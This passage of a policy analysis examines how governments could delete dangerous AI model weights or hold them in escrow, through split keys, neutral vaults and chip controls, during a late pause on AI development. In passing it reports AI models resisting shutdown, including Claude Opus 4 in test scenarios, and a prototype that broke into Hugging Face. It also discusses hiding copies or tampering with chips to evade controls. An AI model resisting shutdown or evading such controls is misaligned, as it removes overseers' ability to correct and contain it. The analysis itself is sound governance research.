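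If a dangerous model were deleted, smaller models distilled from it would keep some of its abilities, and anyone who had saved its answers could train another on them. The developer would also still have the training code, the data and staff who know how to use them. With enough chips, it could train the model again, probably for less than the first time. If the computation needed fell by two-thirds each year, a run that cost $300 million would cost about $33 million two years later.

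| What would have to go | What an inspector could check | What could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in service | Known servers and cloud accounts | Copies nobody recorded |
| Checkpoints, backups and compressed copies | Storage logs and training records | An encrypted drive in a drawer |
| Distilled models and saved answers | The developer's own | Those of customers and rivals |
| Training code and data | Company systems | Personal copies and published methods |
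| Know-how | Very little | Whatever the staff remember |

The last two rows matter less if the pause also covers training. Even if the know-how survived deletion, a cheat without a hidden copy would have to retrain the model, and inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing a run large enough to rebuild a leading model. Hiding the weights would be much less conspicuous because they fit on one drive.

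### Why nobody can prove that no copy survives

Inspectors can make sure that a machine no longer holds the weights, most simply by shredding its drives. If the owner wants to keep the machine, the inspectors could try a proof of secure erasure, which Perito and Tsudik proposed in 2010 for small devices. The inspectors send as much random data as the device can store and then ask for it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns all of it has no room for anything else. The inspectors have to know the device's true capacity and cut it off from other machines, which might otherwise store the data for it.

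None of this helps with a machine the inspector doesn't know about. Copying a file leaves no mark on the original. An inspector could search a company's network for files with the same digital fingerprint as the weights, but compressing or encrypting a copy changes its fingerprint, and a well-encrypted file looks like random noise. Access logs may be incomplete, and an administrator may be able to alter them. Interviews and rewards for whistleblowers might reveal more, since anyone who wanted to run a hidden copy on a large scale would need help.

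Even an honest developer could miss a copy of a model. If a search has a 99 percent chance of finding each of 100 copies, it has a 37 percent chance of finding them all. OpenAI at first missed a checkpoint related to the prototype that broke into Hugging Face. Inspectors who confirm that a developer destroyed every copy it declared therefore still can't rule out undeclared ones.

### Earlier orders to delete models

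American regulators have ordered companies to delete models before, though only far less dangerous ones. Mintz (2024), a law firm, traces the practice to a 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had illegally collected Facebook users' data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered it to delete any algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from the data. In 2021, the FTC gave Everalbum, which ran a photo app, 90 days to do the same.

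A law on dangerous models could use that wording. If it covered anything derived even partly from a model's weights or answers, it would also apply to distilled models, at least those owned by companies within the country's jurisdiction.

According to Lee's workshop draft *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025), the FTC used the remedy in at least nine more settlements. Lee distinguishes orders that punish a company for how it made a model from demands to delete a model because of what it does. The second kind resembles a product recall and is closer to what a late pause would need. She concludes that deletion is often a poor fit because companies build on one another's models, so an order can burden innocent customers while barely affecting the wrongdoer. This objection is weaker for a model that could cause a catastrophe, because its customers would lose access to it under any strict pause.

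The FTC has since become more reluctant to order such deletions. Commissioner Mark Meador said in March that people view them as "the more extreme measures", as Hughes and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*. The same day, the commission released a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required no deletion. OkCupid had given users' photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, in 2014. Clarifai said in April that it had deleted three million photos and the models it had trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026).

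The evidence that Clarifai deleted the photos and models is mostly the company's own word. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos and told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted the models too. A company's word may be good enough in a privacy case, where one forgotten copy does limited harm, but a single surviving copy of a catastrophically dangerous model could defeat the purpose of an order to delete it.

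### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced this bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, in the Senate as S. 5493. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

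According to Reason, the bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any one of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. One is the ability to automate AI research, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Unless the law made an exception for secure storage, a developer that already had such a model could not keep it, even if it stopped selling the model and locked it away. It would have to remove the trait or get rid of the model.

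*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from the day of the announcement, gives the new agency two separate duties. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks, and "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". On that account, the developer of a dangerous model that fell short of superintelligence could keep it after removing those capabilities.

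Developers can't yet reliably remove dangerous abilities from a model. Unlearning doesn't withstand further training, so a thief could probably restore abilities that the developer had removed while the agency watched. Sanders and Casar's summary counts a system as superintelligent if somebody could easily modify it to become so. If the agency judged dangerous abilities by the same standard, it would have to reject most attempts at removal, and the only option left would be to delete the model.

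The definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed before the sponsors introduced the bill. In the September summary, it covered systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, but in the introduced text, according to Stan, a system must exceed human performance in most domains or tasks. The change could determine whether some current models have to be destroyed. On the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". A model that really was about as capable as people would meet the earlier definition but not necessarily the later one.

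Del Schlangen objects in Reason that even under the narrower definition, the ban on precursor traits might cover AI already in use. His objection applies to hacking as well as automated research, since the sponsors' announcement described today's models as able to do both. He concedes that people could argue over whether Anthropic's recent speed-up "greatly" accelerates research, but the ban also applies to any system that can automate research. He adds that the criminal penalties, up to 20 years in prison, cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

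Schlangen's reading is persuasive, but the sponsors may not see the result as a mistake. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar called for an immediate ban on AI "too powerful to control", and both sponsors think developers are already losing control. Open-weight models are a harder problem for them, because anyone in the United States who had downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro might be breaking the law without the government ever knowing.

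The bill is unlikely to pass soon in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Another bill, Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict or shut down a model after a serious incident, and would then require the developer to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of what it did). Serious incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown order, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. Penalties for disobeying could reach $20 million a day.

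*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the preserved weights would help investigators work out what happened. Telemetry shows what a model did, and having the weights too lets investigators repeat the situation with small changes, as the UK AI Security Institute did after its test of Mythos 5. A developer that deleted a model right after an incident would also destroy evidence against itself.

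The department would check compliance through audits, telemetry, on-site inspections or other forensic reviews. This is easier than verifying deletion, since the developer can show an inspector that it still has the weights and that the servers have stopped running them. However, Lieu's draft sets no time limit for keeping the weights as evidence and no security standard for storing them, so they could become a target for thieves.

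The draft also has gaps that would matter in a late pause. It applies only to companies that offer a covered model to others, and only to incidents outside structured testing. It might not have covered OpenAI's break-in, which began during a test and mainly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The sponsors cited the break-in when they introduced the bill on 23 July, although their draft predated its disclosure (Virtualization Review, 2026). A developer that withdrew a dangerous model from the market could also fall outside the bill.

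If Congress passed both bills, one might require a developer to preserve a model that the other forbade it to possess. Lawmakers could avoid the conflict by delaying deletion until investigators finish, or by having someone other than the developer hold the evidence.

### When deletion is worth the loss

Deletion prevents a theft only if no copy has already escaped. Let *s* be the chance that somebody outside already has the weights, *e* the chance that a copy kept by the developer would escape during the pause, *D* the harm from an escape and *V* the value of keeping the model. Deletion is then worthwhile if

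(1 − *s*) × *e* × *D* > *V*.

Suppose *s* is 20 percent and the developer faces a 5 percent annual risk of escape for five years, which makes *e* 23 percent. The left side is then about 18 percent of *D*. If secure storage cut the annual risk to 1 percent, the left side would fall to about 4 percent of *D*. So deletion looks much better if the model would otherwise stay on ordinary servers than if it would be kept on an encrypted drive in a vault. If *s* is high, *V* also rises, because the developer may need its own copy to find out what the thieves can do and prepare defences.

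The formula leaves out some advantages of deletion over a vault. Deletion protects against a bankrupt developer selling the weights or a later government using them. It also makes the pause harder to abandon, which only supporters of the pause would welcome.

The biggest loss from deletion would probably be safety research on the dangerous model itself, which is Bostrom's main reason for pausing late. A government that let a developer train a dangerous model and then deleted it would have accepted the risk of training it and lost most of that benefit. Researchers could still study weaker models, but they could have done that under an early pause.

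Deleting a dangerous model would also take a tool away from defenders, although it may become less useful to them as they fix the software flaws it can find. A government could therefore let defenders use the model for a year and then delete it. This makes less sense if programmers keep adding flaws that only the model can find.

### Possible moral claims of the models

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has released, and of later models that its staff use heavily, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on old models, users' attachment to them and the possibility that models have morally relevant interests. Nobody knows whether they do. If they do, deletion might be a serious, irreversible harm, whereas a stored model could be run again.

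Anthropic was also concerned about safety because, in fictional test scenarios, its Claude Opus 4 model had opposed being shut down and replaced, and sometimes misbehaved when it had no acceptable way to object. A model that expects deletion might have more reason to resist than one that expects storage. This would matter most in a late pause, when the models are most capable of resisting.

The promise doesn't require Anthropic to keep a model running or connected to a network, so the company could keep it by storing the model offline in a vault. Anthropic also made an exception for extreme cases such as a legal requirement, and a ban on possession would presumably qualify. The moral argument therefore counts against deletion but not against a pause. People who give that argument little weight may still accept storage because a few terabytes are cheap to store, though expensive to guard well.

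### Deleting models while rivals keep theirs

A country that deletes its dangerous models while its rivals keep theirs loses the use of its own for research and defence. The benefit depends on how far ahead the country was. Deleting Mythos 5 because of its hacking ability would achieve little now that anyone can download a comparable model. Deleting an unreleased model well ahead of all others would keep its abilities out of circulation until a rival caught up. The country would then have no comparable model to defend itself against the rival's dangerous one.

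That country would probably start retraining well before then, since it would still have the chips and the know-how. It could make its decision more lasting by giving those up as well, but few governments would do so while a competitor kept building.

If both countries agreed to delete their dangerous models, each would have to rely on the other's declaration. A hidden copy costs almost nothing to store and insures against the other side having one. Similar fears of undeclared stocks are one reason the last official samples of smallpox virus still exist. Limits on chips would make a hidden copy less useful.

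A country that could retrain its deleted model in six months has less to fear from a rival's hidden copy, and so less reason to hide one itself. But if the deletion agreement collapsed, both countries could be back where they started within six months. More thorough deletion would give more protection but would be harder to agree on.

Sanders and Casar's bill would make it American policy to seek agreements with other countries, but its pause would start without waiting for them. If the ban on possession also took effect before any agreement, the United States would destroy models it could have offered to delete in return for deletions elsewhere. Countries could instead destroy declared models in stages, with inspectors from the other side watching, but they would have to guard the remaining models until the last stage was finished.

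## Proposals for escrow and international custody of model weights

Governments that don't want to destroy a dangerous model, or don't trust one another to destroy it, could store its weights under joint control. Custody means that the developer no longer controls the weights alone, and escrow adds agreed conditions for returning them. Few plans for a pause include either. The closest designs come from proposals to build AI jointly or to control chips.

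### Splitting the key

The developer encrypts the weights so that nobody can use the file without a key, which is about 32 bytes long even for a two-terabyte model. The developer then splits the key into shares and gives one to each of several parties. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method in which a chosen number of shares is enough to restore the key, and anyone with fewer learns nothing about it.

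Suppose three of five key-holders must agree. The developer draws a curve whose height at any point *x* is

key + *ax* + *bx*²,

where *a* and *b* are random numbers. Each share is the height of the curve at a different point. If the key is 42, *a* is 5 and *b* is 3, the shares are as follows.

| Key-holder | *x* | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 50 |
| China | 2 | 64 |
| The developer | 3 | 84 |
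| An international agency | 4 | 110 |
| A neutral country | 5 | 142 |

Only one curve of this kind passes through any three points, so any three key-holders can work out its height at zero, which is the key. For the first three key-holders, the sum is 3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42. Real systems use much larger numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so that two shares don't rule out any possible key.

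Any three of the five key-holders can release the model, so blocking a release also takes three. A dishonest holder can leak their share of the key, withhold it or submit a false one. A false share would produce the wrong key, but the other holders can use known methods to check a share before using it.

The table shows what happens if each share has a 10 percent chance of reaching a thief during the pause and, separately, a 10 percent chance that its holder loses or withholds it.

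| Shares needed | Chance that a thief gets enough | Chance that nobody can unlock the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The percentages are illustrative and assume that the holders are independent. If the United States tried to steal the weights, it would need only two of the other four shares, and its chance of success would be 5 percent. If the developer were American and the government could force it to hand over its share, the United States would need only one of the remaining three, and its chance would rise to 27 percent. China would therefore have good reason to demand a veto, such as a rule that any release requires both the American and the Chinese share.

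Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this idea to a project that would build AGI, not to a pause. Nine founding countries would each hold part of the encrypted weights, if that proves technically feasible, and six would have to agree to decrypt them. The aim is to stop the United States from taking the model for itself. The United States would have a legal veto over releasing the weights, because a release would need two thirds of the votes and it would hold 52 percent. But if each country's part counted equally, any six of the other eight could still decrypt the model without it.

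Splitting the key protects only the encrypted copy. The developer had the unencrypted weights before encrypting them, and nobody can prove that it deleted every other copy. Releasing the weights is also irreversible, so the key-holders might agree to unlock the model only inside a secure enclave like those in the SL5 draft.

### A vault run by a neutral body

Governments could hand the weights to an international agency. Before sealing the drives, the agency would test the model to make sure the developer hadn't substituted a weaker one. It would also record a digital fingerprint of the encrypted file so inspectors could later confirm that nobody had swapped it.

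The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, runs something similar for reactor fuel. Since 2019 it has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that can't buy fuel elsewhere and that comply with its inspections. The reserve shows that governments can agree on a neutral store with written conditions for release. But no country had to give up a weapon to create it, because the uranium is unsuitable for bombs without further enrichment.

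If the agency held both the drives and the key, its governing board could release or block the model, but a dishonest official could copy the model and the host country could seize the building. If other parties held shares of the key, the official or the host would get only an encrypted file, so a neutral vault works better with a split key.

### Storage at home under foreign inspection

A state that refuses to send its model abroad might agree to keep it in a vault at home, which foreign inspectors would seal and watch with cameras. The state could still take the model back at any time, and the inspectors could raise the alarm but couldn't stop it.

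North Korea showed the weakness of this arrangement. From 1994 it kept about 8,000 spent fuel rods under IAEA monitoring. In December 2002 it removed the seals and expelled the inspectors, and later extracted plutonium from the rods. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Other governments had years to respond but failed to stop it. A country that broke the seal on a model could have it running within hours if it had the key and enough chips.

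A dishonest owner could leave the seal intact and keep a secret copy of the weights while inspectors guard the declared one for years. Storing the weights at home therefore does little to stop the owner from using the model unless inspectors also monitor the owner's chips.

### Joint control of the chips

Another approach leaves the weights where they are and controls the hardware that runs them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips in tamper-proof enclosures, each with a small extra processor that enforces agreed rules on the chip's use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains how several states could set those rules together. In its basic design, all major states must sign a new set of rules before the chips accept it. Each set expires after perhaps three months, and a chip without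 a current set locks itself.

If every state had to sign, any one of them could shut down everyone's chips by refusing. Aarne and Petrie would prevent this by letting some states, such as a majority, extend the old rules. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly keep running its own data centres under the old ones. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but if only three states take part, two could force concessions from the third.

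Chip controls would also restrict the use of undiscovered copies of the weights, since the owner would still need chips to run them. But Aarne and Petrie warn that a cheater might need to break into only one controlled chip to extract a powerful model, which it could then run on older chips without the controls. They suggest that inspectors randomly test one in every 1,000 new chips. This would give them a 63 percent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 tampered chips, but only a 0.1 percent chance of detecting a single one.

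The necessary hardware isn't ready either. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that controls able to withstand attacks by states would take another two to five years to develop, although engineers might then add them to existing chips within one or two years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests a simpler version in which chips need regular cryptographic permission to keep working. This would make stolen or smuggled chips less useful over time but would not be perfectly secure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes requiring several signatures to start a frontier training run. This would not restrict the use of finished models unless the requirement also covered inference.

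| Design | Who can release the model | Who can block its release | What one dishonest party can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key split three of five ways | Any three holders | Any three holders | Leak or withhold one share; the developer can keep another copy |
| Neutral vault that also holds the key | The agency's board | The agency's board | An official can copy the model, or the host can seize it |
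| Storage at home | The owner | Nobody | The owner can break the seal or use a hidden copy |
| Joint control of chips | All the states that sign the rules | Any one of them, while the rules forbid running it | Tamper with a chip, or run the model on uncontrolled ones |

### What the MIRI draft requires of existing models

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is one of the most detailed plans for an international halt, but none of its articles requires existing weights to be placed in custody or deleted. It treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, which it bans above 10^23 operations. This would stop large upgrades but let people keep using the models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, the treaty's limit for new models.

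New models would get closer supervision. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve any training run at the site that used between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. The treaty's technical body could demand copies of the model during and after training and test them at its own facilities. Other countries would not get access without the owner's permission. The technical body would therefore collect weights, but only from runs small enough for the treaty to permit. With suitable security, a government could extend the same procedure to existing models.

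Most of the draft's controls apply to chips. Within 120 days, countries would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the work owners had declared. They could also limit the speed of connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than inference. This would help stop secret training but not dangerous inference. If inspectors couldn't establish that chips were being used within the rules, the owner would have to turn them off.

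The United States and China would each have a veto on the treaty's governing council. Surprise inspections would need the council's consensus, so either country could block one at its own sites, although both would also gather their own intelligence. To leave the treaty, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. It would also have to give up other assets that could help it build superintelligence. These might include model weights, but the draft's only example is chip-making equipment.

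The draft by Scher and colleagues has no custody rule, which makes sense for an early pause. They wrote that running the AI of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much. A late pause would need at least two additions to the draft: a list of models that nobody may run without permission, and a rule about who keeps them.

### When the vault may open

An escrow agreement has to specify when the owner gets the weights back. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studied the closely related problem of how to end a limit on training. None of the arms control and environmental agreements he reviewed set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most dealt instead with a country that wanted to leave before the agreement had achieved its purpose.

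A fixed time limit is easy to verify but doesn't track the danger. If restrictions could be lifted only when no serious AI incidents had occurred, anyone who wanted to keep them would be tempted to cause an incident. Finke considers progress in safety the most accurate criterion, but it is harder to measure. In one experiment he describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and none got harmful answers in all ten test cases. After the developers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days.

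Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the countries still disagreed after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire. Any country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

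A custody agreement would also need a rule for what happens to the weights if talks fail. If the vault returned them automatically, a state that wanted its model back could reject every proposed condition and wait. If they stayed locked, a state that wanted a permanent pause could do the same. Keeping them locked is safer because the custodian can release a model later but can't recall one it has already released. However, some states would refuse to sign on those terms.

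The four months' notice may also be too short for a late pause. Finke chose it because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. A state that got its own weights back would not need to train a model and might already have the chips to run it. The treaty could require longer notice before the vault returned any weights.

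Finke also mentions a more favourable arrangement, in which states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt AI development by withholding its key. Scher and colleagues describe a similar option that they left out of their draft, in which the US and China would each have kill switches in the other's chip clusters. A state that took its model back early would then have few places to run it. However, a rival could also shut down ordinary AI services during an unrelated dispute. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting small clusters run at all times, which would limit the damage but let somebody run a stolen model on a small scale.

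Finke assumes that states will not have this power over each other. They would then comply mainly to protect their reputations, and that motive may not be enough if one of them thinks it can win a decisive advantage.

### Smallpox, plutonium and chemical weapons

Smallpox virus is a close precedent because one sample, like one copy of a model's weights, can produce any number of copies. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, countries destroyed their samples or sent them to two approved laboratories, now in Atlanta and near Novosibirsk, which WHO inspects. In 1986, a WHO committee recommended destroying the remaining stocks, but governments have repeatedly put off the decision. Some want live virus for developing vaccines and drugs, and some fear that hidden stocks exist. No known outbreak has come from either site, so custody has worked reasonably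 well for the declared samples.

The international agreement to keep smallpox only in two laboratories, in Atlanta and Novosibirsk, did not account for every sample. In 2014, staff found forgotten vials of the virus in a government laboratory near Washington. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, said after defecting that the Soviet Union had secretly made smallpox into a weapon. The Novosibirsk laboratory had belonged to that programme. Canadian scientists later built the related horsepox virus from mail-order DNA for about $100,000, so guarding every smallpox sample would no longer prevent somebody from making the virus again. Locking up model weights has the same limitation, because somebody could train a similar model again.

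Inspectors can weigh plutonium and enriched uranium to check whether any is missing. If 100 kilograms enter a plant, 60 leave and 39 remain, somebody has to explain the missing kilogram. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inspector's records would still balance. Weighing has limits even for nuclear material. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measurements are uncertain by 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the eight kilograms that the IAEA assumes could be enough for a bomb.

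The destruction of chemical weapons shows that states will sometimes give up whole arsenals. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and destroyed the last of them in 2023, 11 years after the final extended deadline. Until then, each country guarded its own stocks while international inspectors checked the destruction. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes in 2013, but UN investigators later found that its government had used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. Concealment is a greater problem for model weights than for chemical weapons, because a developer that hides one copy keeps the whole model, not just a small part of an arsenal.

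### Whether one vault is too tempting a target

Holding every dangerous model in a single vault might be safer than leaving the models where they are, even though the vault would attract the best spies in the world. If five developers each had an independent 5 percent annual chance of losing a model, the chance of at least one loss in five years would be 72 percent. A vault with a 1 percent annual risk, which might require SL5 protection, would have about a 5 percent chance of a loss over the same period. The vault's annual risk would have to reach about 23 percent to match the combined risk of the five developers.

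Moving five models from their developers into a single vault reduces the number of targets only if the developers give up their own copies. If they keep them, the vault adds a sixth target. A successful break-in at the vault could also expose all five models. Governments could reduce the damage by encrypting each model with a different key and splitting each key into shares held by different people.

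### Inspectors who leak and custodians who gain power

Suspicion of inspectors is well founded. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspection teams in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Inspection bodies can also be targets. In 2018, Dutch authorities expelled four Russian intelligence officers for trying to hack the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention.

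Inspectors can check a sealed vault's seals, its cameras and the encrypted file's fingerprint without reading the weights, and guards can search the inspectors for storage devices. Scher and colleagues' draft forbids inspectors to remove drives or data from training sites. The risk of leaks is greater if inspectors have to examine a running model or supervise safety research, because they then see the model's answers and perhaps some of the developer's methods.

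A custodian that could also run the models might become the most powerful organisation in the world. Governments can avoid this by giving the custodian neither the key nor enough chips, and by requiring several states to approve any use. Aarne and Petrie point out that if every state has to approve new restrictions on chips, the state most willing to take risks sets the limit. Requiring every state to approve opening a vault lets the most cautious state decide, so unanimity is a better rule for releasing a dangerous model than for restricting one.

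### Whether states would hand over military models

States have usually refused to put their most valuable weapons under international control. The IAEA's founding statute allows for international storage of surplus fissile material, but talks about a plutonium store ended in 1982 without agreement. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked out ways to verify material from dismantled warheads without revealing the warheads' design, but never put them into practice. The countries with the largest chemical arsenals gave them up, but they also had nuclear weapons.

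A model that can break into a rival's military networks would be especially hard to give up, since its owner might be using it every day. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive inspections at sensitive military data centres. That would make their treaty easier to accept but would leave those sites good places to hide a model.

Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of whether states would keep such a bargain. Let *u* be the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping the present balance of power, *r* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for everyone, and *c* the chance that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Cheating pays if

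*u* × (1 − *r*) × *c* > 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the present balance and a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, a state gains by cheating only if it has more than a 74 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as the present balance, a 56 percent chance is enough.

A hidden copy of a dangerous model would raise *c*, because the cheat could skip the training and might use the model to speed up its research. So in a late pause, each side has more reason to cheat and to suspect the other. Limits on chips would lower *c* by restricting how many copies of the model the cheat could run. Rivals that could not agree on those limits would have little reason to trust each other's vaults.
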